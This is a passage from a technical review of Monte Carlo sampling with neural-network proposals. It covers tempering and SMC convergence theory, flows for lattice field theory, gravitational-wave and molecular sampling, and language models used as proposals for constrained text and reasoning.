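One remedy is to alternate the network's proposals with small random moves. Each move requires a density evaluation but no network call, and these moves correct errors in the shape of each mode. They rarely cross between modes, an objection Yoshua Bengio has raised to MCMC. If the best route passes through states e^−15 times as probable as the modes, a crossing takes on the order of 3 million steps.

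The program can also draw some proposals from a broad distribution, such as the prior, instead of from the network. In the fever example, the posterior is at most 39 times the prior for any diagnosis. If 10% of proposals come from the prior, M is at most about 390 however bad the network is, and the bound falls below 1% after 1,800 steps. Most draws from the prior are wasted. When the evidence rules out nearly everything the prior allows, M becomes too large for the bound to be useful.

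Tempering lowers the barriers between modes by raising the target density to a power between 0 and 1, which flattens it. At a power of 0.1, a barrier of e^−15 becomes e^−1.5, or 0.22, and small random moves can cross it. Parallel tempering runs one chain at each of several powers and proposes swapping states between neighbouring chains. An acceptance test on the swaps preserves every chain's distribution, so the chain at power 1 still samples the original target. The user has to run all the chains but usually keeps only the output of the chain at power 1.

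*Rapid convergence of tempering chains to multimodal Gibbs measures* (Son, 2026) analyses how convergence time grows as the target's temperature falls and its modes sharpen. For a plain Langevin process, which follows the slope of the log density with added noise, the time grows exponentially with the inverse temperature. Son's bound for parallel tempering grows as the eleventh power of the inverse temperature. This is a large improvement in theory, but halving the temperature still multiplies the bound by about 2,000. The bound doesn't require the locations of the modes to be known, but it does require each mode to keep a non-negligible share of the probability at every temperature.

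Tempering can also slow sampling down. *Simulated Tempering and Swapping on Mean-Field Models* (2015) describes a target for which simulated tempering, where a single chain changes temperature, is exponentially slower than an ordinary chain. Crossing between the two sides of this target is harder at higher temperatures.

A similar idea can help during training. In *Mitigating mode collapse in normalizing flows by annealing with an adaptive schedule*, Wang, Chi and Dinner (2025) gradually moved a flow's target from an easy distribution to the real one. On a model of a biochemical oscillator, their method estimated the normalizing constant in a tenth of the computing time of a widely used MCMC method. But they set the schedule using the effective sample size, which cannot detect a mode the flow has already lost.

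### When intermediate distributions are enough

SMC can use the same flattened distributions as its stages and move the particles with a Markov chain after each resampling. Particles do not have to cross between modes at the end if enough of them were in each mode at the start.

Mathews and Schmidler (2022), in *Finite Sample Complexity of Sequential Monte Carlo Estimators on Multimodal Target Distributions*, prove that the cost grows polynomially with the size of the problem under these conditions:

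- The number of stages grows at most polynomially, and the density ratio between neighbouring stages stays bounded.
- The chain that moves the particles mixes quickly within each mode, even if it never crosses between modes.
- No mode's share of the probability becomes extremely small at any stage.

The conditions hold for two Gaussian peaks of equal width and for the mean-field Ising model, in which each of d up-or-down spins interacts equally with all the others. For the Ising model, the bound on the number of particles grows roughly as d². This growth rate leaves out the constants, which are very large. With two modes, ten stages, a smallest share of one quarter and an allowed error of 0.1, the theorem requires at least 4.7 billion particles. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

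Lee and Santana-Gijzen (2024), in *Convergence Bounds for Sequential Monte Carlo on Multimodal Distributions using Soft Decomposition*, prove a similar result that allows particles to move between modes. Their bound also depends on the smallest share that any mode has at any stage. They suspect this is too strict, since a small share should be harmful only if it grows again later.

This can happen when peaks differ in width. Suppose two Gaussian peaks in 100 dimensions each hold half the probability, and one is twice as wide as the other. At a power of 0.5, the narrow peak holds about 10^−15 of the probability. A sampler with a million particles would almost certainly have none left in the narrow peak when that peak regained its share. The early loss of influenza particles in the fever example was a milder version of this problem.

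Different intermediate distributions sometimes help. For the Potts model, where each site takes one of several colours, *Error Bounds for Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for Multimodal Distributions* (2015) cites a proof that simulated tempering runs in polynomial time with specially designed intermediate distributions. Designing them required knowledge of that model.

### Targets with no known remedy

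No general method can solve every multimodal problem efficiently. *On the query complexity of sampling from non-log-concave distributions* (2025) shows that if an algorithm can learn about a smooth target only by evaluating its density and slope at chosen points, the number of evaluations it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A narrow mode could be almost anywhere, and splitting each of 100 dimensions in half gives about 10^30 regions to search. *Sampling from multi-modal distributions with polynomial query complexity in fixed dimension* (2025) gives an algorithm for which the number of evaluations is polynomial in everything except the dimension.

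Some distributions that look simple are hard to sample. *Simulated Tempering Langevin Monte Carlo II* (2018) gives a polynomial-time guarantee for mixtures of Gaussians with the same shape. It also shows that if the widths of two components differ by even a constant factor, no algorithm limited to evaluating the density and its slope can match that guarantee.

These limits do not strictly apply to a network that has other information. A network trained on simulated causes and evidence can learn where the modes are, because the simulator produces each mode in the right proportion. A target given only as an energy function provides no such examples. Ciarella, Trinquier and colleagues (2022), in *Machine-learning-assisted Monte Carlo fails at sampling computationally hard problems*, tested several learned samplers on a version of the Potts model related to colouring random graphs, and all of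 them failed.

### Checking the sampler on simulated cases

Simulation-based calibration tests a sampler on cases where the true cause is known. It draws a cause from the prior, simulates evidence from that cause and runs the sampler on the evidence. It then ranks the true cause among the sampler's draws. Given the evidence, the true cause is a draw from the posterior, so every rank is equally likely if the sampler is correct.

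If every simulated case had a posterior like the missed-mode example, with the second mode at higher values, the true value would exceed all of 99 posterior draws in about half the cases, compared with 1% for a correct sampler. A few dozen cases would expose the error. Each case needs its own run, so testing 200 cases with 10,000 steps each takes 2 million steps.

Passing the test does not guarantee a correct answer for a particular patient. A failure that affects one case in 10,000 would probably not appear among 200 test cases. A sampler that ignored the evidence and returned draws from the prior would also pass, because those draws have the right distribution on average. The simulator also supplies the test cases, so the test cannot show that the simulator resembles reality.

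### Spending the same time on one larger network

A sampler that calls a network 2,000 times takes at least 2,000 times as long as one pass through it. The same time per patient could instead be spent on one pass through a much larger network. If that network's estimate of a 70% probability is off by one percentage point, a sampler needs about 2,100 independent draws from the target to be as accurate, and more if the draws are correlated or unevenly weighted.

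The sampler is more accurate when the network is badly wrong. The three-state network gives state 3 a probability of 10% when the true value is 70%, and drawing more uncorrected samples doesn't remove that error. Weighting 100 draws gives an estimate with a typical error of about 8 percentage points, and this error shrinks with more draws.

| Error | One-pass network | Corrected sampler | How to detect it |
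|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proportions among modes that the network reaches | Permanent | Shrinks with more draws | Uneven weights, or simulated cases |
| A mode that the network almost never proposes | Permanent | Persists until the sampler finds the mode | Simulated cases, or a separate search for modes |
| Random variation between runs | None if the network outputs probabilities directly | Shrinks with more draws | Repeated runs |
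| A model that does not match reality | Present if training used the model | Present | Real data with known answers |

To check whether the one-pass network's samples have uneven weights, a user must evaluate both the target density and the network's density at each sample. These evaluations are most of the computation that importance sampling requires.

Correction can also make an answer worse. In the Gaussian example with 1,000 coordinates, the uncorrected network gets each coordinate's mean wrong by 0.45 standard deviations. If a program weights 10,000 complete draws, nearly all the weight usually falls on one of them, so the weighted estimate of each mean is little better than a single draw and is typically off by about one standard deviation. The effective sample size would be close to 1, so the diagnostic would reveal the problem, at least in this case.

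## Results where the target density is known exactly

Some scientific problems have an exact formula for the target density, so we know what the sampler should converge to. Researchers have long used neural networks to propose candidates in three of them: simulating quantum fields on a grid, working out what produced a gravitational wave, and sampling the shapes of a molecule. The method has worked best on gravitational waves, where each case has about 15 unknowns. It is still experimental on the largest field simulations, which have millions of unknowns.

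### Quantum fields on a grid

Lattice field theory replaces space and time with a grid of points. A configuration gives the field's value everywhere on the grid, and its probability is proportional to e^(−S), where the action S is the formula that defines the theory. Physicists average measurable quantities over many configurations drawn from this distribution. The main application is quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of quarks and the gluons that bind them.

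The standard sampler is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Its main weakness is critical slowing down, where the chain needs many more steps to produce a configuration independent of the last one as physicists make the grid finer to approximate continuous space.

*Flow-based generative models for Markov chain Monte Carlo in lattice field theory* (Albergo, Kanwar and Shanahan, 2019) tested a network on two-dimensional φ⁴ theory, which has one real number φ at each grid point. The action is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring values, plus m²φ² + λφ⁴ at each point. The grids ranged from 6 × 6 to 14 × 14, or 36 to 196 unknowns.

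The network was a normalizing flow with 8 to 12 coupling layers. Each layer leaves half of the grid points unchanged and stretches and shifts the other half by amounts computed from the unchanged values. The next layer swaps the halves. Each layer is exactly invertible, and multiplying the stretches gives the change in volume, so the program can calculate the flow's density at any configuration it proposes. An ordinary Metropolis-Hastings test then accepts or rejects each proposal. Training minimised the reverse KL divergence, which required only the flow's own output and the action.

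Albergo and colleagues trained one set of flows to a 50% acceptance rate for proposals and another to 70%. At both rates, the number of steps per independent configuration stayed roughly constant as the grid grew. For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and a simpler sampler that updates one grid point at a time, the number of steps grew as a power of the grid's width, with exponents between 0.3 and 2. All three samplers gave the same physical results within statistical error.

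The stopping rule explains much of this constancy, because models for larger grids were trained longer to reach the same acceptance rate. Training took one to two weeks of GPU time, and the largest grid needed about ten times as many rounds as the smallest. Albergo and colleagues compared how the samplers' computing requirements grew, not their total running times. They also tested only settings where the distribution does not split into two modes.

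Del Debbio, Marsh Rossney and Wilson (2021), in *Efficient Modelling of Trivializing Maps for Lattice φ⁴ Theory Using Normalizing Flows*, measured how much training was needed on grids of up to 20 × 20. They used more flexible layers and much smaller networks, which reduced the training needed. Even so, the number of training configurations grew as roughly the ninth power of the correlation length (the distance over which field values stay related), and larger networks barely helped. Their grids were always about four correlation lengths wide, so going from 20 × 20 to 40 × 40 would require about 500 times as much training.

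Del Debbio and colleagues also estimated that a chain needs about 5 steps per independent configuration when it accepts 52% of proposals, and about 100 when it accepts 16%. But a high acceptance rate can be misleading. On a 6 × 6 grid with two modes, one positive and one negative, training with large steps and small batches produced a flow that generated fields of only one sign. The sampler accepted this flow's proposals more often than those of two flows that covered both signs. The researchers could recognise the error because the action is symmetric, so both signs must be equally probable.

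Abbott, Albergo and colleagues (2022), in *Aspects of scaling and scalability for flow-based sampling of lattice QCD*, derived what happens when a fixed flow built from local operations runs on a larger grid. If the grid is much wider than the correlation length, distant regions are nearly independent and their errors multiply:

ESS(V) = ESS(V₀)^(V/V₀)

Here ESS is the effective sample size as a fraction of the draws, and V is the number of grid points. Suppose ESS is 90% on a four-dimensional grid. Doubling every side multiplies V by 16 and reduces ESS to 19%. Doubling every side again reduces it to about 2 in a trillion.

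Abbott and colleagues did not think this ruled out the approach, because realistic QCD grids are only 4 to 10 correlation lengths wide, and making the grid finer at a fixed physical size does not trigger the effect. They were more sceptical of the growth laws themselves. In one test, gradually increasing the batch size instead of reducing the learning rate cut the training needed to reach an ESS of 20% by a factor of 110, but only by a factor of 12 for an ESS of 60%. In another, one of the smallest networks had a lower ESS than the larger ones but produced more effective samples per second. They concluded that little can be inferred about QCD from results on toy models, and that only full-scale experiments can settle the question.

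### Lattice sampling in 2025 and 2026

Work on plain flows still relies heavily on small grids. *Analytic Bijections for Smooth and Interpretable Normalizing Flows* (2026) reports an ESS of 32–40% on a 20 × 20 φ⁴ grid, depending on the type of layer. When the target had two modes, a naively trained flow collapsed onto one of them and still had an ESS of 90%. A layer that respects the symmetry between positive and negative fields addressed the problem. *Particle Monte Carlo methods for Lattice Field Theory* (2025) used a flow as a baseline on a 10 × 10 grid, and training was by far the largest part of the flow's running time.

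The most advanced results in four dimensions come from stochastic normalizing flows, which alternate learned transformations with ordinary Monte Carlo updates. *Generalizable Equivariant Diffusion Models for Non-Abelian Lattice Gauge Theory* (2026) describes them as scaling much better with grid size than plain flows. *Ergodic topology sampling toward the continuum with Stochastic Normalizing Flows* (Bonanno, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2026) applies them to gluons without quarks, on grids 30 to 50 points wide in each dimension, the largest of which has about 200 million unknowns.

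Gluon configurations fall into classes labelled by a whole number, the topological charge. On fine grids, the barriers between classes become so high that an ordinary chain almost stops crossing them. Opening a small patch of the grid's boundary lets the charge change more easily, but it also changes the target. Bonanno and colleagues therefore proceed as follows:

1. Run an ordinary chain with the patch open.
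2. At regular intervals, copy the current configuration and close the patch in 200 to 1,600 small steps. Each step applies a learned transformation near the patch, then an ordinary Monte Carlo update for a patch closed to that degree.
3. Add up the change in the action caused by each transformation and each closing of the patch, minus the logarithm of the transformation's volume change. If the total is W, give the finished configuration the weight e^(−W).

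This procedure is close to sequential Monte Carlo without resampling, and the weights make the averages correct for the closed grid. The ESS was 34–40% at every grid spacing. The learned part is tiny by deep learning standards. Its coefficients fall into nine groups, and training them on a grid 16 points wide added almost nothing to the total computation. The learned coefficients made the procedure about three times as efficient as the same loop without them, though the loop, which contains no network, still does most of the sampling.

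The computation required grew as about the 3.6th power of the inverse grid spacing, compared with about the seventh power for the standard chain. Bonanno and colleagues judge that their method needs more computation than the standard chain at spacings down to about 0.048 femtometres and less below about 0.038. The evidence for this crossover is thin. At 0.039 femtometres, their figures imply about 12,000 updates per independent measurement for the flow and 8,500 for the standard chain, though the figure for the standard chain is uncertain by about half. At their finest spacing, 0.030 femtometres, the flow needed about 40,000 updates. They did not run the standard chain there, but extrapolating with the seventh power gives about 53,000.

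Parallel tempering is a stronger competitor than the standard chain. It also uses chains whose patches are open to different degrees, and it needs no network. Bonanno and colleagues call it highly efficient, but they did not compare how much computing it needs with how much their own method needs. They hope to combine the two.

*Machine learning for lattice QCD* (Kanwar, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports that no machine-learning method that preserves exactness had become the default in large-scale calculations by late 2025. It attributes this to software as well as algorithms. Most machine learning uses Python libraries, while lattice groups have spent decades tuning their own code for supercomputers. Adapting a specialised network to run on thousands of processors takes substantial re-engineering.

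Flows may be more useful for reducing the noise in measured quantities than for generating whole configurations. *Variance reduction in lattice QCD observables via normalizing flows* (2026) uses them this way, and *Generalizable Equivariant Diffusion Models for Non-Abelian Lattice Gauge Theory* describes them as very effective for this purpose.

### Gravitational waves

When two black holes merge, detectors record a faint signal mixed with noise. About 15 numbers describe the merger, including the masses and spins of the black holes, their distance and their position in the sky. General relativity predicts the signal for any choice of these numbers. If the noise is Gaussian with a known spectrum, the log-likelihood is, up to a constant, minus half the sum over frequencies of the squared difference between data and prediction divided by the noise power at that frequency. Multiplying the likelihood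 by the prior gives the target density.

Astronomers usually explore this density with MCMC or nested sampling, which gradually narrows a set of points towards regions of higher likelihood. Both start from scratch for every event.

*Swift sky localization of gravitational waves using deep learning seeded importance sampling* (2021), an early attempt to use a network, inferred only a merger's position in the sky. It started from the network's approximate sky map for a simulated merger and used importance weights to turn it into the exact posterior. Some of the network's maps were too crude for the reweighting to be efficient.

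Dax, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, extended the approach to the full set of parameters. They trained a normalizing flow on simulated mergers with added noise. Given data from a real event, the flow proposes complete sets of parameters. The program weights each set by its prior times its likelihood, divided by its density under the flow. The sets are drawn independently rather than in a chain, so many processors can share the work.

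One study analysed 42 black-hole mergers observed by the LIGO and Virgo detectors, using two models of the signal. The median sample efficiency, which is the effective sample size divided by the number of draws, was about 10%, roughly 100 times that of standard samplers. At this rate, 5,000 effective samples would take about 50,000 likelihood evaluations, compared with about 5 million for a standard sampler.

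The average weight also estimates the normalizing constant, which astronomers call the evidence and use to compare models. At 10% efficiency the variance of the scaled weights is 9, so 100,000 draws give the logarithm of the evidence a standard error of √(9/100,000), or about 0.01. Dax and colleagues found that their uncertainty in the log evidence was about a tenth of that from standard methods.

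The same weights show when the network has failed. An unusual merger, or a burst of noise unlike anything in the training data, can put the flow's draws in the wrong place. A few draws then carry most of the weight, and the efficiency drops sharply. At an efficiency of 0.1%, 100,000 draws are equivalent to only 100 independent samples. A one-pass network would have returned an equally confident answer whether its draws were good or bad. With the weights, the user can see the problem and either draw more samples or return to a standard sampler for that event.

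As described earlier, this check cannot detect a mode that the flow never proposes, although training on simulated pairs makes missing a mode less likely. The weights also correct the samples only towards the assumed model. If the noise was not Gaussian, or the predicted signal was inaccurate, even a sampler with 100% efficiency would return the wrong masses.

Detector noise also changes during an observing run, so a trained network can become outdated. *Adapting to noise distribution shifts in flow-based gravitational-wave inference* (2022) compares networks trained on noise spectra from the start of a run, from the whole run and from a synthetic model of how the spectra vary. For real events, it uses importance-sampled posteriors as the reference. *BilbyFlow* (2026) presents neural inference as a user-friendly tool for gravitational-wave astronomers.

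### The shapes of molecules

A molecule at a fixed temperature takes each shape with probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is the shape's energy, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant. The energy comes from a force field, a formula that adds up contributions from bonds, angles and pairs of atoms. The classical method, molecular dynamics, simulates the atoms' motion in steps of about two femtoseconds. If a molecule changes shape once per microsecond, the simulation therefore takes around 500 million steps per change.

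In *Boltzmann Generators* (2019), Noé, Olsson and colleagues trained a normalizing flow to generate molecular shapes directly. The program then weighted these shapes by the Boltzmann formula. Their examples included BPTI, a protein with 892 atoms. They described many of the atoms by bond lengths and angles, which makes the network's task easier but requires tailoring the coordinates to each molecule.

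Most later work has studied much smaller molecules with fewer such aids. The weights are very sensitive to small errors in position, because two atoms that overlap slightly have a very high energy. An error that raises a shape's energy by 20 kT reduces its weight by a factor of about 500 million.

Tan, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Equilibrium Sampling with Sequential Boltzmann Generators*, dealt with this by adding a second stage. A transformer-based flow first proposes x, y and z coordinates for every atom. The program then moves the proposed shapes gradually towards the target with Langevin steps and weights them by sequential Monte Carlo, so a nearly correct shape can relax before the program evaluates it. They sampled peptides (short chains of amino acids) with three, four and six units, which earlier Boltzmann generators had been unable to do in these coordinates.

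The largest molecule in this line of work is Chignolin, a chain of ten amino acids that folds into a hairpin. *Autoregressive Boltzmann Generators* (2026) credits Tan and colleagues with the first flow to model it. The paper's own network generates a molecule piece by piece instead of using an invertible map, and multiplies the conditional probabilities to get the density. After the researchers tuned the sharpness of its output on validation data, it matched the reference distributions of energies and bond rotations more closely than the rival networks did on every peptide tested. These scores measure agreement with a reference simulation, not the computation needed per independent sample, so they cannot show whether the network needs less computation than molecular dynamics.

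Training a separate network for each molecule also loses much of its benefit if the training examples come from a long simulation of that molecule. *Transferable Boltzmann Generators* (2024) trains one network on many peptides and applies it to new ones. Some of its samples have the wrong bonds between atoms, or the wrong chirality, meaning that part of the molecule is a mirror image of what it should be. Wrong bonds give a sample high energy and therefore negligible weight. A complete mirror image has the same energy as the correct molecule under many force fields, so the program needs a separate rule to exclude it.

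### Where the network earns its cost

| Problem | Unknowns | Modes | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ⁴ field | 36 to 400 | One or two | The flow's own output |
| Gluon field | Up to 200 million | Many, with high barriers | Runs on a smaller grid |
| Black-hole merger | About 15 | Often several | Unlimited, from a simulator |
| Short peptide | Tens to hundreds | Many | Mostly molecular dynamics |

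The number of unknowns that the network has to get right at once matters more than the total number. Bonanno and colleagues kept the ESS usable with 200 million unknowns because their learned transformations alter only the neighbourhood of a patch three to six grid points wide. A plain flow has to generate the whole field, and its errors accumulate across the grid.

Multiple modes cause the most trouble when a network trains on its own samples. The gravitational-wave flow avoids this by training on simulated mergers. The φ⁴ flows trained only on their own output and could miss half the probability while their scores improved, but physicists knew the symmetry and could build it into the network. For the gluon field, opening the boundary let the sampler move between modes, and the network only helped repair the side effects. A peptide's folded shapes can't be derived from a comparable symmetry,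 so the training examples have to come from a simulation that has already found them.

The φ⁴ action is quick to calculate, which speeds up the network's training and correction but also speeds up an ordinary chain. The network helps most when the chain needs many evaluations to produce an independent sample. Kanwar and colleagues express this as a break-even point, which is the computation spent on training divided by the computation saved per independent sample, ignoring the chain's warm-up period.

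Suppose training takes as much computation as 10 million chain steps, and the flow then produces each independent sample with the computation of 100 steps. The flow breaks even after about 1,000 samples if the chain needs 10,000 steps per independent sample, but only after 100,000 if the chain needs 200. Abbott and colleagues note that training can use far more configurations than a typical QCD study collects, which makes the break-even point hard to reach. They recommend retraining an existing flow for nearby settings of the same theory, so that the initial training serves more than one setting. The gravitational-wave network spreads its training computation further, because it can analyze every new merger within its training range without retraining.

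## Language models as proposals for text, theories and programs

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the product of the chosen tokens' probabilities is the exact probability of the whole text. A sampler can therefore use the model as a proposal network without training it further or estimating any densities. The target is harder to specify. Physics supplies the target density for a gluon field or a black-hole merger, but nobody has a formula for a correct proof or a sound theory. Researchers have to choose a substitute, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

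### Text that has to follow a rule

The simplest target is the model's own distribution restricted to texts that follow a rule, such as the grammar of a database query language. Programs usually enforce the rule by masking. Before choosing each token, they set the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1. Every finished text then follows the rule, but some texts appear far more often than they would under the target distribution.

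Suppose a model writes two words. The first is "red" with probability 0.8 or "blue" with probability 0.2. The second is "sky" with probability 0.05 after "red" and 0.8 after "blue". The user requires the second word to be "sky".

| Text | Probability under the model | Correct share under the rule | Share with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| red sky | 0.04 | 20% | 80% |
| blue sky | 0.16 | 80% | 20% |

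Masking doesn't change the probabilities for the first word, because either word can still lead to an allowed text. It then forces "sky" after "red", which the model would rarely have written there. Running the model without a mask and discarding every text that breaks the rule would give the correct shares, but it would waste 80% of the draws here and nearly all of them under a strict rule.

Importance weights correct the shares with less computation. At each step, the program records how much probability the mask left before rescaling, and it multiplies these amounts to get the text's weight. This weight equals the target density divided by the proposal density, because the two differ only by the rescaling. "Red sky" gets a weight of 1 × 0.05 and "blue sky" gets 1 × 0.8. Of 100 masked texts, the 80 red ones have a total weight of 4 and the 20 blue ones have a total weight of 16, which gives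 the correct shares of 20% and 80%.

SMC applies these weights and resamples after every token, so in a longer text it would drop most of the "red sky" openings before spending more computation on them. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) describes this approach and the guarantees it inherits from ordinary SMC. SMC's usual limits also apply. With ten particles, about one run in nine starts with "red" in all ten, and reweighting cannot then produce a blue sky.

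Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, combined masks with checks that are too slow to run on every possible next token. The mask enforces the grammar, because a program can test the whole vocabulary against it. Executing a half-written script with each of tens of thousands of possible next tokens would take too long, so the sampler executes only the version that each particle has produced and multiplies the result into that particle's weight.

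They tested the method on four tasks with ten particles each. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters generated the text in three of them, and one with 70 billion parameters generated the Python code in the fourth.

| Task | Slow check | Model alone | Masking only | SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State a planning goal formally | Simulate the plan | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.419 |
| Write Python for data science | Run the code on a test case | 0.213 | No mask used | 0.407 |
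| Write a database query | Match columns to tables | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.620 |
| Write a new molecule | Validate the partial molecule | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.577 |

The scores are accuracies, except for the molecules, where they measure resemblance to known drugs on a scale from 0 to 1.

Most of the improvement came from the slow checks, which give the sampler information that the model alone lacks. The weights that correct the distortion from masking helped modestly, and on the planning task they made no significant difference. Resampling during generation helped more. In three of the four tasks, SMC with a tenth of the particles did at least as well as a method that applied the same weights only to finished texts.

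Loula and colleagues compute the proposal density exactly, because the program already needs the rescaling factor to draw a token. When even the grammar is slow to check, they use random estimates of the weights instead. These estimates are unbiased, so the sampler still converges to the right target as the number of particles grows.

In these experiments, people wrote the rules and the checks. In *Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes them. GPT-4o reads the user's request and writes a short sampling program, which runs many particles of text from Llama-3.2-1B, a far smaller model. If the user wants the word "Glasgow" at a certain position, the program inserts it and multiplies the particle's weight by the probability that the small model gives to "Glasgow" there. Resampling then removes most of the texts in which the word fits badly.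 On tightly constrained sentences and puzzles, the small model outperformed GPT-4o and came close to o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

This system also uses computed densities in its weights, but GPT-4o writes the target distribution. If GPT-4o misreads the request, adding particles brings the output closer to the wrong one.

### Scoring a solution step by step

A parser cannot check whether a partial solution to a mathematics problem is likely to lead to the right answer, so *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) uses a second network, called a process reward model. This model takes the problem and the steps so far and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Each particle is a partial solution. The language model adds one step to every particle, the reward model scores the results, and the program resamples the particles.

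The intended target is the language model's probability for a solution multiplied by the scores of its steps. The unmodified language model makes the proposals, so its probability cancels out of the weights, which depend only on the scores. The correction is approximate because the scores are a network's estimates. The published algorithm also resamples in proportion to e raised to the score, not to the score itself. A partial solution with a score of 0.9 is about 2.2 times as likely to be copied as one with a score of 0.1, whereas weights proportional to the scores would make it nine times as likely. Using the exponential keeps more variety among the particles but changes the target.

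Puri and colleagues see the variety as an advantage, because random resampling lets some lower-scoring partial solutions survive. Search methods such as beam search keep the highest-scoring ones, so they rely fully on a reward model that is sometimes wrong.

Each method had a budget of 64 generated solutions per problem on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

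| Language model | Single answer | Weighted best-of-64 | Tree search | Particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8 | 47.8 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 59.0 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

Best-of-64 draws complete solutions and uses the reward model only to choose among them. The tree search is a parallel version of beam search. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it needed 128 solutions to match the particle method's result with 8.

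The score in the last row equals that of OpenAI's o1-preview on the same problems, but o1-preview did better on harder ones. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, the particle method solved 7 with the best Qwen model, the tree search solved 6, and o1-preview solved 12. The reward model has 7 billion parameters, so for the smallest Llama model, part of the improvement may come from using a larger network.

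### Sharpening a model's own distribution

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses no reward model. Its target is p^α, the language model's own probability for a complete text raised to a power such as 4. With α = 4, a text that is twice as probable as another under the model is 16 times as probable under the target. A later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), states the assumption behind this target, that solutions with higher probability under a model tend to be correct more often.

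The power distribution is easy to confuse with low-temperature sampling, a standard setting in language models. Low-temperature sampling raises the probabilities of the next token to the power α, rescales them, draws a token and moves on. Suppose a text starts with A with probability 0.4, and A has only one possible continuation. Otherwise it starts with B, which has three equally likely continuations. With α = 4, the methods give these results:

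| Text | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and its continuation | 40% | 16% | 84% |
| B and one given continuation | 20% | 28% | 5% |

Low-temperature sampling chooses the first token without regard to what follows, so it favours B, the more probable first token. The most probable complete text starts with A, and low-temperature sampling produces that text less often than plain sampling does. In reasoning problems, B would correspond to a tempting first step that leads to many mediocre solutions.

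Masking causes the same kind of error because it also rescales each token's distribution separately. The same repair works for low-temperature sampling. The program weights each text by the product of the totals it divided by when rescaling. The total at the first token is the same for both openings, but at the second it is 1 after A and 1/27 after B. Of 100 low-temperature texts, about 16 start with A and 84 with B. After weighting, their shares are about 84% and 16%.

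Karan and Du used Metropolis-Hastings instead:

1. Extend the text by a block of tokens.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and regenerate everything after it.
3. Accept or reject the new version with the acceptance test.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then return to step 1 for the next block.

The program has the probability of every token it draws or replaces, so it can compute the proposal probabilities in both directions. If the unmodified model makes the proposals, the acceptance probability is the ratio of the new ending's probability to the old one's, raised to the power α − 1 and capped at 1. With α = 4, the program accepts an ending half as probable as the current one with probability 1/8. The acceptance test is exact, and the output is approximate only because each chain is short.

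On MATH500, the sampler, using the base model without further training, came close to the accuracy of a model trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for reasoning models. The sampler was more accurate on HumanEval, a set of coding problems outside the area in which the GRPO model specialised. Repeated runs of the sampler also gave more varied solutions than the GRPO model did.

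*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tried the same method on a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and found little benefit. It used 16 blocks with 10 steps each. Each step regenerates half the text so far on average, so one answer requires generating more than 40 times as many tokens as plain sampling. The table shows the percentage of AIME problems solved. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token.

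| Problems | Greedy decoding | Standard sampling | MCMC on p^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30) | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 |
| AIME 2022–2024 (90) | 11.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

MCMC also made some outputs worse. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 7% to 13%. The target distribution may be the cause. Once a language model has repeated a phrase several times, it usually gives another repetition a high probability, and raising probabilities to the fourth power favors repetitive text even more. If the target is the cause, a longer chain would produce more repetition, because it would follow the target more closely.

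Other work has concentrated on reducing computation. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, observe that a language model is nearly certain of most tokens, so regenerating from a random position often proposes almost the same words. The few positions where the model has real alternatives tend to cluster. Their sampler proposes changes near those positions, tries several alternatives at once, and skips blocks where the model is nearly certain. They describe it as approximate. An exact version would have to account for the probability of the reverse move, which changes when the new text has different positions to choose from.

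*What RL Brings to Reasoning* also tested a selective sampler, which applied MCMC only where a separate classifier predicted it would matter. With 16 attempts per problem, the selective sampler solved 24% of 120 AIME problems at least once, compared with 30% for standard sampling. Its single-attempt accuracy was almost unchanged.

*Power-SMC* (2026) replaces the chain with particles that grow one token at a time. It ran 7 to 40 times faster than the Metropolis-Hastings version because the particles can run in parallel, and it was at least as accurate in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

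### Solutions that share one opening

*Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of sampling from p^4 on MATH500. One sampler divides each solution into up to 16 chunks and resamples after each chunk. Another adapts parallel tempering, which the paper calls replica exchange, by keeping one text at each of 16 lengths instead of one at each temperature. To swap neighbouring texts, it adds a chunk to the shorter one, cuts the last chunk from the longer one, and applies an acceptance test. Both samplers compute the proposal density from token probabilities.

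| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 68.5% | 63.3% |
| Replica exchange | 74.6% | 67.9% |
| SMC | 77.0% | 70.2% |

Both samplers improved faster than Karan and Du's chain as computation increased. To correct an early mistake, a chain has to regenerate most of the solution, and it accepts such large changes much less often than small ones.

Best-of-N, which has no sampling guarantee, matched SMC and beat both replica exchange and the MCMC chain. It draws several complete solutions and keeps the one with the highest probability under the model. As N grows, its output approaches the single most probable text, not a sample from p^4. He et al. conclude that the exact target may not matter for most uses of language models.

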